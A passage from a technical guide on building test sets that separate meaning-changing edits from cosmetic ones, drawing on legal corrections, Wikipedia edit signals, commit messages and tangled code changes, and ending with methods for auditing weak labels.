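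Other countries allow broader changes under similar names. In the UK, the *Consolidation of Enactments (Procedure) Act 1949* lets drafters make "corrections and minor improvements" when they combine several acts into one. These can include resolving an ambiguity, which Australia's editorial power does not allow.

### Which legal labels to use

| Label or record | How to use it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
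| Australian corrections of spelling, typeface or alphabetical order | Directly, as cosmetic | Readers would have understood the old text in the same way |
| Amending act that changes an amount, rate or deadline | Directly, as material | Someone must pay or do something different |
| Australian "misdescribed amendment" | Ignore the label and compare the texts | The edit includes the amendment itself |
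| Renumbering, new cross-references, added "and" or "or" | Lawyer's check | The edit may change which rules apply together |
| RegTrack's rewordings and reference updates | Lawyer's check | A new term or citation may have a different scope |
| EU corrigendum | Lawyer's check, except for obvious slips and changed figures | The label covers both kinds of edit |
| Non-substantive codification | Lawyer's check | The drafters' intention may not match the new words |
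| Changed citations in a tax commentary | Only to find versions worth reading | Other important updates count as insignificant |
| Treaty keywords | Not as a label for edits | They record the topic, not the duty |

The lawyer should see the old and new provisions, with the definitions they depend on, before seeing the official label. Otherwise an "editorial" label could anchor the lawyer's judgment, as the program's suggestions may have anchored RegTrack's annotators.

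## Edit summaries and reverts on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and no official has to classify the changes. Each saved revision comes with records from the editor, the software and later editors of the page, and test-set builders can use any of these records as a weak label.

| Signal | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Edit summary, the editor's short comment | "Fixed typo" suggests a cosmetic edit, "new figures" a material one | It may be blank, vague or true of only part of the edit |
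| "Minor edit" box | The editor thinks nobody could dispute the change | The software ticks it for some reverts |
| Tags | A tag such as "references removed" points to lost content | Many tags only record which editing tool someone used |
| Bot account | Routine work, often on links or formatting | Some bots update populations and other figures |
| Revert, an edit that undoes an earlier one | Somebody objected to the earlier edit | People also revert changes of style and formatting |
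| Survival in later versions | Other editors accepted the edit, or overlooked it | Corrected commas survive as well as corrected dates |

### Missing and misleading summaries

The edit summary is the only signal in which editors describe the change in their own words, but they often leave it out. *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46% of edits to English Wikipedia articles in August 2023 had no summary. The share was 74% for people who weren't logged in and 38% for editors with more than 1,000 edits.

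Two of the researchers also read 100 edit summaries, 25 from editors at each of four experience levels, excluding bots and reverts. Both judged 23 misleading, and at least one judged 46 misleading. Following Wikipedia's guidance, they counted vague summaries such as "updated" as misleading, as well as false ones. The rate across Wikipedia is probably lower, because a small number of editors make a large proportion of the edits, and only 12% to 32% of the most experienced group's summaries were misleading.

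A vague summary does little harm to a test set, since it matches no keyword and the edit stays unlabelled. A partial summary is worse, because if someone writes "copy edit" on a revision that also changes a date, a keyword search will label the whole revision cosmetic. One editor in the study's examples wrote only "lede; infobox", which names two parts of the page. GPT-4 described the same edit as concerning the religious status of Denis-Auguste Affre, a French archbishop, and the stage his canonisation had reached.

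Using a language model to write missing edit summaries adds no independent evidence about what the edits did, because the model is given only the changed text. The summaries may still make edits easier to read, and human judges preferred GPT-4's summaries to the editors' own.

### Yang's test of comments as labels

Yang and colleagues tested how well comments predict their 13 categories of edit intention. One classifier used 16 features of each comment, including its length and whether it contained strings such as "pov", "clarify" or "simplif". A second ignored the comments and used information about the editor, the changed text, and signs of vandalism or reverting, while a third used both sets of features.

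| Information | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guesses the same category) | 0.370 | 0.042 |
| Comments alone | 0.528 | 0.310 |
| Everything except comments | 0.583 | 0.487 |
| Everything | 0.621 | 0.597 |

Micro-F1 pools the decisions from all categories, so common intentions count for more than they do in macro-F1. Comments alone score lower than the other information alone on both measures. Adding comments to the other information raises micro-F1 by only 0.038 but macro-F1 by 0.110, which suggests that comments help mainly with rare intentions.

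That second gain may be inflated. Rare intentions hardly appeared in the random sample, so Yang and colleagues searched comments for keywords and added 200 revisions for each of 11 intentions. To find point-of-view edits, for example, they searched for "npov" (neutral point of view) or "neutral". Many of the rare examples were therefore in the data because their comments contained the kind of keyword that the classifier used.

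The researchers didn't trust the keywords as final labels, because editors may leave the comment blank, mention only one of several intentions, or write something inaccurate or irrelevant. The first author therefore labelled all 2,200 added revisions by hand. The published percentages give a rough idea of how often the keywords were wrong. The added revisions raised the number of point-of-view edits from about 15 (0.3% of 4,977) to about 158 (2.2% of 7,177), so at most about 150 of the 200 revisions found with point-of-view keywords can have received that label. For disambiguation, the same calculation gives at most about 120 of 200.

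These scores are for sorting edits into many categories. Comments might work better for separating meaning-changing edits from cosmetic ones, since confusing copy editing with wikification would no longer count as an error. But they might work less well for the partial summaries that matter most.

### Minor edits, reverts and survival

The rule for the "minor edit" box is close to the definition of a cosmetic edit. ISFDB's *Help:Minor edit*, from a science-fiction database whose wiki uses the same software as Wikipedia, says that a change of meaning is never minor, even if it only adds or removes "not". But editors don't have to follow the rule, and the software sometimes marks meaning-changing edits as minor. Fandom's *Help:Minor edit*, from a company that hosts wikis, explains that the software marks every "rollback", a quick revert of the last editor's work, as minor, on the reasoning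 that an edit and its rollback cancel out.

A test set usually compares one version of an article with the next, so an edit and its revert count as two changes even though together they leave the text as it was. Suppose a vandal changes a bridge's opening date from 1932 to 1832 and an administrator rolls the edit back. Both edits are material because they change what the article asserts, although the rollback is flagged as minor. An edit and the edit that exactly undoes it always deserve the same label. A builder can therefore label one and copy the label to the other, but should then treat the two as duplicates.

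A missing "minor edit" flag is also weak evidence that an edit changed the meaning. People who aren't logged in can't mark edits as minor, so even their typo corrections are unflagged.

A revert shows that someone disliked an edit, but people dislike cosmetic edits too. Yang and colleagues ran their classifier on newcomers' first editing sessions. Among newcomers who soon stopped editing, wikification (links and formatting) made up 14.0% of reverted edits and vandalism 16.0%. The classifier makes many mistakes, but these figures don't support labelling reverted edits as material.

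Survival has the opposite problem, because good meaning-changing edits and good cosmetic edits both tend to last. *HelloFresh* (2024), a test of language models on recent editorial decisions, classifies Wikipedia edits by looking at a later revision of the article. That makes sense for predicting which edits other people will accept, but acceptance is weak evidence of whether an edit changed the meaning. It also keeps only edits of more than 50 characters to discard small changes, and this filter would probably remove an inserted "not".

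### Forty-three million inserted and deleted phrases

Because the records around an edit are unreliable, some researchers have selected edits by the form of the change instead. Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues (2018), in *WikiAtomicEdits*, collected 25.7 million insertions and 17.2 million deletions from Wikipedia in eight languages. Each edit adds one continuous phrase to a sentence or removes one from it.

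Their program stripped the markup from successive snapshots of an article and split the text into sentences. It compared each old sentence with the new ones up to five places before or after its position, and picked the one with the highest BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. It kept the pair if a single insertion or deletion explained the whole difference. The collection can therefore contain an added "not", but it can't contain a replacement of MUST with SHOULD. (WiCoPaCo, the French corpus, has the reverse limitation.)

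The researchers sorted 100 random insertions by hand:

- 43 added new information.
- 24 refined a claim, for instance by narrowing or hedging it.
- 11 changed how the text names someone or something, such as by adding a first name.
- 9 improved grammar or flow.
- 13 were errors, including spam and vandalism.

The first group is material. The refinements need closer reading because a hedge such as "apparent" can weaken a firm statement, and many of the errors probably changed the meaning too. Between 43 and 80 of the 100 may well be material, far above the 17.5% of Yang's random revisions that had an elaboration or fact-update label. The two samples use different units, but a builder who takes only insertions should expect a much larger share of material edits than in Wikipedia as a whole.

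Faruqui and colleagues also showed people an original sentence and the inserted phrase, and asked them to put the phrase where it belonged. For English, individual annotators chose the editor's position 66% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 sentences in which at least one annotator had chosen a different position and nobody had called the edit an error. The two positions gave equivalent meanings in 49 sentences and significantly different meanings in 22. The difference was slight or ambiguous in 13, and the other 16 were annotators' mistakes.

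The comparison is between two positions for the same phrase, so the 49 doesn't measure how many Wikipedia edits preserve meaning. Even pairs in the middle group can differ in factual meaning. In one pair, the first sentence has a woman who "moved to Australia in 1964" and attended a university, while in the second she attended the university in 1964. The researchers call this a minor difference, but if she moved in 1963, the first sentence would be false and the second could still be true.

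### How VitaminC turned revisions into claims

Under the rule about situations, annotators imagine a case that one version describes correctly and the other does not. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, had people write such cases down. Their dataset, VitaminC, is used to test programs that check claims against evidence. It uses the old and new versions of a Wikipedia sentence as contrasting evidence.

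The team started with about 200 million revisions, mainly from heavily viewed articles and the articles they link to. A classifier trained on Yang's labelled data picked out the edited sentences most likely to contain a factual change. Annotators examined 304,671 of these and judged 107,056 (35%) to be factual, meaning that someone could write a claim supported by only one of the two versions. Other annotators then wrote the claims, where possible one supported only by the old version and one only by the new.

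One revision changes the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million is true according to the old sentence and false according to the new one. Another edit moved the number of COVID-19 recoveries from before the number of deaths to after it. Annotators marked this edit non-factual because it would not change whether any claim about either number was true.

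The real revisions produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Schuster and colleagues added 163,180 pairs from constructed edits, in which annotators rewrote a sentence so that it supported a claim it had refuted. A builder who wants only natural edits would need to remove these constructed pairs, which are a third of the 488,904 total. Three more people judged 2,000 pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7065, but this measures agreement on whether evidence supports a claim, a judgment made after an edit has already been classed as factual.

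The sentence pairs that annotators rejected are as valuable for a detector as the claims. They are cosmetic edits, or at least good candidates for them, that a classifier had ranked as likely changes of fact. Because the pairs were ranked this way, the 35% can't serve as an estimate of prevalence.

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reuses the dataset and finds that about 47% of the real revisions in it alter a number. A program that compared only digits could catch nearly half of the material edits, so a builder should report separate scores for edits that don't change a number.

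Schuster and colleagues also tested a model trained on PAWS, a collection of Wikipedia sentences that a program had altered, partly by swapping words. The model scored an F1 of 93.42 on PAWS but only 60.48 at recognising factual revisions, slightly below a method that only measured how much text had changed (63.56). The best model trained on VitaminC's revisions reached 83.18. Both collections consist of Wikipedia sentences, so this comparison is better evidence than the Swiss government pages that the naturalness of edits matters. It isn't a clean test either, because PAWS labels show whether two sentences are paraphrases, while VitaminC labels show whether a fact changed.

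### Language models as annotators

Language models can now do some of the sorting that annotators used to do. *WIKISTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find changes to scientific content in an article's history. The system compares each edited section with its previous version and assigns one or more of ten labels, such as new scientific information, or a label for non-scientific edits.

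To test it, four people with scientific training labelled 1,387 section edits from articles on biology, computer science and neuroscience. On the 104 edits that all four labelled, the average kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.89. GPT-5-mini did best of the seven models, with a macro-F1 of 0.83, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.82. People compared with one another scored 0.91. Better instructions raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.69 to 0.82, but adding worked examples to the improved prompt lowered it to 0.78.

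Despite their average scores, the models are weak on the edits that are hardest to catch. For "change in scientific narrative", which covers shifts of framing or viewpoint, F1 was 0.52 for GPT-5-mini and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.72 for people. One such edit, to the article on DNA sequencing, changes "easier" to "only possible" in a sentence about getting good data from purified DNA. If a laboratory gets good data from impure DNA with extra effort, the old sentence is true and the new one is false. Newer models may do better on these edits, but a builder should check that before accepting their labels.

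The categories don't correspond directly to material and cosmetic edits. An added link counts as scientific, though it usually leaves the meaning unchanged, while a corrected birthplace might count as non-scientific. The sample also over-represents scientific edits. The researchers used a language model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, to label every section edit in the histories of 30 articles, then drew examples from across its predicted categories. Non-scientific edits make up about 31% of the sample but most of the full histories. Important edits that the model misclassified as routine may be under-represented.

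*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) compares Russian Wikipedia articles with altered copies on a rival site. A model summarised the factual changes in each edit in at most 40 words, and a program then grouped the summaries by topic. Summarising the edits removes much of the noise from formatting. For a test set, however, the prompt would have to let the model answer that no fact changed, or it might invent a change for a cosmetic edit.

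### One revision from its signals to a label

Šakota and colleagues include an August 2023 edit among their examples with the summary "fixed link to aias awards, it was at 5th, not 7th", which refers to video game awards. Suppose the record also shows that a human editor marked the edit as minor, it was tagged as made with the visual editing tool, nobody reverted it, and the text was the same a year later.

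The account type and the tag don't indicate whether the edit changed the meaning. The edit lasted a year without being reverted, which suggests that other editors accepted it, but they might have accepted either kind of edit. The minor flag suggests a cosmetic edit, and so does a keyword search that finds "fixed link". A reader has to read the rest of the summary to learn that a number was wrong.

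The annotator then has to compare the two versions, including the link markup. If the sentence already read "5th" and only the link pointed to the 7th awards, the edit is cosmetic. If the sentence read "7th", the edit is material, because the claim that the nomination came at the fifth awards is false according to the old version and true according to the new one. The second case is more likely, since Šakota and colleagues kept only edits that changed a sentence. The provisional label is therefore material, despite the minor flag and the keyword.

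## Commit messages and tests in code repositories

A builder can often test whether a software edit changed the meaning instead of asking someone to judge it. For this purpose, a program's meaning is its behaviour: the results it returns, the files it writes and the errors it raises. Under the rule about situations, each input to a function is a situation, and a computer can often run both versions of the function on thousands of inputs in seconds.

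Commit messages are easy to collect, but getting old code to run takes work. It therefore makes sense to use the messages to find candidate edits and then run the code to check them.

### What developers call their changes

Programmers call a cosmetic edit to code a refactoring. It changes the structure of the code but not its behaviour, for instance by splitting a long function into two. In 1976, E. Burton Swanson divided software maintenance into three categories. Corrective maintenance repairs faults, adaptive maintenance fits a program to a changed environment, and perfective maintenance improves a program that already works. Like the edit intentions on Wikipedia, these categories describe the purpose of the work. Perfective maintenance includes both refactorings and changes in behaviour, such as a faster search that returns its results in a different order.

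Many projects follow Conventional Commits, a format in which each commit message begins with the type of change. The LLVM project, which makes tools for building compilers, has its own tag for harmless changes.

| Label | Usual meaning | Provisional label | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| feat | New feature | Material | The commit may include some tidying |
| fix | Repaired fault | Material | The fault may have been in a comment |
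| perf | Better performance | Undecided | Rounding or the order of results may change |
| refactor | New structure, same behaviour | Cosmetic | Unusual inputs may get a new result |
| style | Formatting | Cosmetic | Indentation affects behaviour in some languages |
| docs | Documentation | Cosmetic for the code | The documentation may have a new meaning |
| NFC (LLVM) | No functional change | Cosmetic | It records what the developer believed |

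Some LLVM developers write NFCI instead, for "no functional change intended", which is more accurate because the tag shows only what the developer intended. Before using either tag, a builder should run a sample of the tagged commits to see how often the developers were wrong.

Many commit messages provide no usable label. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 23,000 projects in which 14% of the messages were blank, and another of five active projects in which about 44% lacked sufficient detail.

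### Bug reports that aren't about bugs

If a commit cites an entry in the project's issue tracker (many don't), the entry's type is a second weak label. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects by reading the discussion and, where that left doubts, the code change. They found that 42.6% had the wrong type. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were about something else. One was a complaint that the Tomcat web server ignored a setting, which the developers resolved by correcting the spelling of the setting's name in the documentation.

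These figures are probably too low, because the second researcher rechecked only the reports that the first had marked as wrong. But they overstate the problem for a test set, because a feature request filed as a bug still leads to a change in behaviour and is still correctly labelled "material". The label is clearly wrong for reports that led only to new documentation (5.1%) or a refactoring (2.8%). Another 22% were improvements or miscellaneous tasks, which may or may not change behaviour. Labelling every "bug" as material would therefore be wrong for between 8% and 30% of the reports.

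"Improvement" is a much worse label. Only 38.8% of the reports filed under it were improvements, while about 26% were requests for new features and 11% were requests for refactoring. Even the correctly labeled reports cover different kinds of changes, since the researchers' definition of an improvement includes both fixing typos and supporting new file formats.

### Does "refactor" mean refactoring?

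Researchers have often identified refactorings by searching commit messages for keywords. AlOmar, Mkaouer and Ouni (2019), in *Can refactoring be self-affirmed?*, object that such studies never checked whether a refactoring had taken place. Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009), in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, had already compared several kinds of evidence, including more than 3,400 commits, and concluded that commit messages were no use for predicting refactoring. This is probably partly because developers often refactor while doing something else, such as fixing a bug, and mention only the main task.

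That conclusion is less of a problem for a test set than it sounds, because the builder can still find candidates even if the keyword misses most refactorings. The builder needs to know how many commits labelled "refactor" changed behaviour, and a study of how well messages predict refactoring doesn't measure that.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can spot a message that doesn't match its commit. They took 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify the messages in one of seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, changing "add" to "remove", inventing a purpose or leaving out a significant change. The same model then summarised each code change, and the team discarded pairs whose intended label conflicted with the summary. This left 32,160 original messages and 19,967 false ones.

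Six open-weight models classified the pairs. On average, they correctly identified about 86% of the true messages and 64% of the false ones. The paper reverses these two rates, but its results for the seven kinds of mismatch are consistent only with the order given here. The best model overall, gpt-oss-20B, detected 96% of invented additions but only 52% of false purposes.

When a test set labels edits by their effects, a commit message that misstates an edit's purpose hardly matters. A message that omits a change matters far more, as when a developer writes "cleanup" on a commit that also changes a result. The model caught 81% of the omissions, but the benchmark has only 176, each designed to hide a significant change. A real omission may concern a single line, which is probably harder to notice.

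Since the team made the false messages, the benchmark can't show how often real ones are wrong. The filter removed more than a third of the original messages, but that share isn't an error rate either, because a message like "fix build" can be true of a commit and still not match a summary of its code.

### Several changes in one commit

Labelling edits by commit message can produce errors even when the message is accurate. Suppose a developer fixes a crash, tidies some indentation and renames a variable, then commits everything as "fix crash on empty file". If every changed line is labelled by that message, the indentation edits are marked as meaning-changing, and a detector that correctly does not flag them is scored as having missed a change.

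Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, inspected commits from five Java projects and found that between 7% and 20% of the bug fixes, depending on the project, were tangled, meaning that they served more than one task. This range comes from the extended version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*; the original abstract gives "up to 15%". They classified a commit only when they had no doubt, which left 2,498 of the 3,047 bug fixes undecided. Of the 549 they did classify, 298 (54%) were tangled. The share among all the bug fixes could be anywhere from 10% to 92%, depending on how many of the undecided ones were tangled.

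They also use "tangled" more broadly than a test set requires. A commit that fixes two bugs is tangled by their definition, but both edits are material, so a single label is correct for both.

In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020), four people labelled each of the 289,904 lines changed in 3,498 bug-fixing commits. A label counted if at least three of them chose it. The second column of figures covers production code, excluding tests and examples.

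| Label | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Fewer than three agreed | 14.9% | 17.4% |

Only a quarter of the lines in a typical collection of bug fixes would therefore be correctly labelled "bug fix". Much of the rest is easy to remove, because test files usually have their own folders and a program can recognise comments and whitespace.

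The lines on which people disagreed are harder. From the votes in the clear cases, Herbold and colleagues estimate that a labeller had about a 9% chance of a random slip on a line of production code. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, exactly two of the four labellers would make one on the same line with probability

6 × 0.09² × 0.91² ≈ 0.04

or on about 5,800 of the 144,863 lines. In fact, 20,722 lines lacked agreement and had at least one vote for "bug fix". Most of these disputes were about whether a line belonged to the fix, to a refactoring or to an unrelated improvement, so even experienced programmers often can't settle the label by reading.

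### Changes that only look large

One small decision can also alter hundreds of lines. A developer of Azureus, a file-sharing program, renamed a class "to make it easier on my brain". Every line that mentioned the class had to change, and the commit touched 77 functions and more than 700 lines.

Kawrykow and Robillard (2011), in *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories*, use this commit to introduce what they call non-essential changes, which are cosmetic and generally preserve behaviour. These include the effects of renaming, changes to redundant keywords, and new variables that only hold an intermediate result. In one example, `this.old = val` becomes `newValue = arg`. The two lines share almost no text but do the same thing, because the developer has only renamed both variables and dropped an optional keyword.

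Across more than 24,000 commits from seven Java systems, between 2.6% and 15.5% of function updates consisted entirely of non-essential changes. These figures exclude edits to whitespace and comments, so the share of cosmetic updates must be higher. Renaming accounts for 86% of the non-essential lines. A builder should count the 77 altered functions in Azureus as one edit, as with the department renamed in forty policies.

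Renaming a function breaks any program outside the repository that still calls it by its old name, so the edit is material for anyone who maintains such a program.

### Splitting a commit

A builder can separate most tangled commits in four steps:

1. Set aside changes to tests, documentation, comments and whitespace.
2. Restore the old names in the new version and compare again. Any difference that disappears came from renaming.
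3. Group the remaining changes that belong together.
4. Apply each group to the old version by itself and check that the program still builds.

The second step follows Kawrykow and Robillard's method. For the third, Herzig and Zeller start with every change in a group of its own and score how likely each pair is to belong together. The score draws on five clues: how close the changes are within a file, how close their folders are, whether their functions call one another, whether they use the same variable, and whether developers have often changed the two files together. The program merges the best-matched pair of groups and repeats. It scores two groups *A* and *B* by their most closely related members:

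score(*A*, *B*) = max of score(*a*, *b*) over all *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*

Herzig and Zeller tested the method on commits that they had combined themselves, and told the program how many tasks to look for. On average it put 80% of the changes in the right group when there were two tasks, 66% when there were three and 58% when there were four. Almost any division into two groups gets about half the changes right, so the 80% is less impressive than it looks. The program also groups changes by task rather than by effect, so it may keep a bug fix together with the refactoring that prepared for it. A person therefore needs to correct the program's output.

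Software that recognises refactorings can help too. RefactoringMiner compares the grammatical structure of two versions and reports, for example, that someone extracted a variable. *Which Refactoring Reduces Bug Rate?* cites a precision of 98% for it, against 35% for a similar program, Ref-Finder. Yet in Herbold and colleagues' data, 21.6% of the lines RefactoringMiner marked as refactorings were part of the bug fix, according to at least three of the four labellers. Both results can be right, because a program may correctly recognise the form of a refactoring but miss a side effect, such as a function that now runs before another instead of after it. Herbold and colleagues used version 1.0, and later versions may do better.

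### Running both versions

Once an edit stands alone, the builder can label it by execution.

1. **Build both versions** with the same compiler, settings and external libraries. Otherwise a difference may come from a library update. If either version fails to build for an unrelated reason, this method can't label the edit.
2. **Run the existing tests on both.** The tests from the new version are especially useful, because developers often add one for the bug they have just fixed. If that test fails on the old code and passes on the new, the behaviour changed. Repeating each run helps to exclude tests that pass or fail at random.
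3. **Generate further inputs** for the changed function. These should include random values and, above all, values at the edges: zero, negative numbers, empty lists, missing fields and the numbers on either side of any limit in the code.
4. **Compare everything the function does**, including its errors and any files or data it alters. Times, memory addresses and other details that vary between runs of the same version don't count.

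If the two versions of a function behave differently on an input that the function is supposed to handle, the edit is material. The builder can store that input with the label. Anyone can then check the label by running both versions on it, which makes it easier to verify than most gold labels for laws or policies.

Matching outputs are much weaker evidence than differing ones. If two versions give the same results on 1,000 random inputs, they probably differ on fewer than 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000) of inputs drawn in the same way, but a change to one unusual case may affect far fewer than that. More tests reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it, since no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. Existing tests can also miss the edited lines, and Herzig and Zeller warn that relying on them would rule out most changes. The label "cosmetic" should therefore come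 with the number of inputs tried and a note of whether they reached the changed lines. A careful reader should then look for an input on which the versions differ.

Researchers can also use tests to trim a bug fix. Herzig and Zeller cite work by Dallmeier, who reduced the fixes in two projects to a set of changes sufficient to make the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were needed. The other half may still affect behaviour that no test covers, so it isn't necessarily cosmetic.

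The builder also has to decide in advance what counts as behaviour. An edit that makes a program finish a millisecond sooner usually isn't material, but in the software for a car's brakes a delay could violate a requirement. As with other documents, an edit is material only if the difference matters to the purpose of the code.

### A commit called "cleanup"

Take an invented search engine, written in Python, that lets other programs choose how many results they receive per page:

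```python
def results_per_page(requested):
    # 0 means: return only the number of matches
    if requested is None:
        return 20
    return requested
```

A developer saves a commit with the message "cleanup". It removes blank lines from several files, renames a variable inside another function and shortens this one:

```python
def results_per_page(requested):
    # 0 means: return only the number of matches
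    return requested or 20
```

The commit message suggests that every change in the commit is cosmetic. Splitting the commit into separate edits shows that the blank-line changes are cosmetic. The variable rename is too, because restoring the old name removes the difference. The shortened function needs a test to check whether it still behaves the same way.

Both versions build, and the project has two tests for the function. Both versions return 20 when no size is requested and 50 when the requested size is 50. A builder who relied only on these tests would confirm the wrong label.

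In Python, `requested or 20` gives 20 when `requested` is zero as well as when it is missing, because both count as false. If the builder tries zero, the old version returns 0 and the new one returns 20. A program that requested only the number of matches now also receives a page of results. The comment shows that zero is a legitimate request, so the edit is material.

Random inputs would probably have missed it, because a draw of 1,000 whole numbers between zero and a million has only about a one in a thousand chance of including zero. Reading the code might not have helped either, since the new line looks like a tidier version of the old ones.

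The answer could depend on whether the label describes the function or the whole program. If the rest of the program rejected zero before calling this function, no user would notice the edit. The edit would be material for the function but cosmetic for the program, so the test set has to state which one the label describes.

### Comments left behind

The cleanup also made the function's comment false, although nobody edited the comment. *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (Panthaplackel et al., 2020) attributes most such mismatches to developers who change code without updating the comment. These pairs of comment and code occur naturally, and they are closer than two versions of a function to the task a detector really has to perform, because the comment describes what the code should do.

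Early programs looked for narrow kinds of mismatch between comments and code. According to *HatCUP* (2022), a system for updating comments, Tan and colleagues checked comments about topics such as locks and interrupts against fixed rules. Panthaplackel and colleagues trained a model on 40,688 examples from 1,518 Java projects to judge whether ordinary comments matched the code. The model did better when it was given the code from before the change as well as the current comment and code. A test set should therefore record whether the detector may use the old version, since there is no old version when a detector compares a specification with a newly written text.

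A builder could collect mismatched pairs by finding commits that change a function and its comment together, then pairing the old comment with the new code. Some of those pairs will still match, because the developer only corrected the comment's spelling. Functions that changed while their comments stayed the same are a poor source of matching pairs, since some of those comments are out of date. Later commits that correct only the comment may be a better source of mismatches. If the new comment describes behaviour the code already had, the old comment was wrong, and the commit history shows for how long.

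A change in behaviour doesn't always create a mismatch between the code and its comment. If the comment in the search engine had been "Choose the number of results per page", it would be true of both versions. The edit to the code would still be material, but a detector that compared the comment with the new code should not flag it. Test sets therefore need one label for whether the behaviour changed and another for whether the comment matches the new code.

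A mismatch between a comment and its code also doesn't show which one is wrong. If a developer broke the function by accident, a system that updates comments automatically might change the line about zero to match the new code. The comment and the code would then agree, and the only evidence of the mistake would be in the revision history.

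## Checking and combining weak labels

Edit summaries, commit prefixes and erratum types are weak labels, and each has an error rate that the builder doesn't know in advance. People have to check a random sample to estimate it. Combining several signals sometimes lowers the error rate, though less often than one might hope.

### Writing signals as rules

It helps to write each signal as a small program that takes an edit and returns "material", "cosmetic" or nothing. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that builds training data from such programs, called labelling functions. The option to return nothing is important because a program that searches for "refactor" shouldn't label an edit whose message lacks the word.

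Suppose a builder has extracted 5,000 edits from Java projects and written four rules:

| Rule | Vote | Edits covered | Edits in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message begins with "refactor" or "style" | Cosmetic | 1,400 (28%) | 30 |
| Only comments or whitespace changed | Cosmetic | 900 (18%) | 150 |
| Message begins with "fix" or "feat" | Material | 1,700 (34%) | 150 |
| A new test fails on the old code | Material | 400 (8%) | 30 |

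Coverage is the share of edits on which a rule votes, and an edit is in conflict if rules vote for both classes. The 150 whitespace edits in "fix" commits are easy to settle because the message describes some other part of the commit. A person needs to check the 30 "refactor" edits with a failing test.

The two cosmetic rules overlap on 120 edits, so together they cover 2,180. Of these, 180 have conflicting votes, which leaves 2,000 with only cosmetic votes. The lack of conflict is poor evidence that these 2,000 labels are right. A message can't begin with both "refactor" and "fix", so only the test rule could contradict a "refactor" label, and that rule covers few edits.

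### Auditing one class

The builder draws 200 of the 2,000 cosmetic edits at random and has people compare the two versions of each. They find that 14 are material, an error rate of 7%. Another random draw might have contained 9 or 20, so the builder should also report a 95% Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.07, *n* is 200 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from 4.2% to 11.4%, or about 84 to 228 of the 2,000 edits. This method also works when the checkers find very few errors. If they had found none, the interval would run from 0 to 1.9%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would put the error rate at exactly zero.

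The audit should record which rule produced each label. About 137 of the 200 edits would come from the "refactor" rule and 63 from the whitespace rule alone. If all 14 errors are among the 137, the "refactor" rule is wrong about 10% of the time and deserves more checks. (Extra checks on one rule need sampling weights before they can count towards the overall rate.)

The builder can correct the 14 wrong labels, but about 126 of the 1,800 unchecked edits are probably material too. A published test set should either state that estimate with its interval or contain only the checked edits. The edits labelled material need their own audit, since their error rate may be quite different.

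The interval accounts only for sampling error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* classifies 100 randomly chosen corrections to EU laws and counts 46 as serious, with an interval of 37 to 56. But 26 of those are serious only because they change a provision's scope, which the paper calls its most debatable category. Excluding them lowers the count to 20, so the definition of "serious" affected the result more than sampling did.

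### What wrong labels do to a score

Let *e* be the share of "cosmetic" edits that are really material, *f* the detector's true false-alarm rate and *d* its detection rate, the share of material edits it flags. The detector flags some of the edits that are truly cosmetic and most of the mislabelled ones, so

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *e*) × *f* + *e* × *d*

With *e* = 0.07, *f* = 5% and *d* = 90%, the measured false-alarm rate is 4.65% + 6.3%, or about 11%. This is more than twice the true rate, and over half of the apparent false alarms are correct detections. Errors among the "material" edits also inflate the miss rate. If 7% of those edits are really cosmetic, a true miss rate of 10% is measured as 16%.

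The equation also works in reverse:

*f* = (measured rate − *e* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

Using 7% in the correction recovers the true rate of 5%, but using the ends of the audit's interval gives 0.8% and 7.5%. An audit of 200 edits can therefore show that the measured rate is too high, but it is too small to correct that rate precisely.

Both versions of the equation assume that the detector flags mislabelled material edits as often as other material edits. This is often false, because a change that a developer overlooked may also be hard for a detector to catch. If the detector flags only 40% of the mislabelled edits, the measured rate is about 7.5%. Correcting with 90% would put the true rate near 1%, which is too low. The estimate can instead be too high when a vague message such as "cleanup" covers an obvious change in behaviour.

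The builder can test the assumption by running the detector on the 14 errors from the audit. If it flags 6 of them, its estimated flag rate on such errors is 43%, with an interval of 21% to 67%, which is wide but excludes 90%.

Label errors may affect comparisons between detectors less than they affect the measured rates. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten test sets were wrong, yet correcting or removing the errors it found did not change the ranking of models. This offers some reassurance when choosing between detectors, but estimating how many false alarms to expect each week still requires correcting for label errors.

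### Estimating accuracy from agreement

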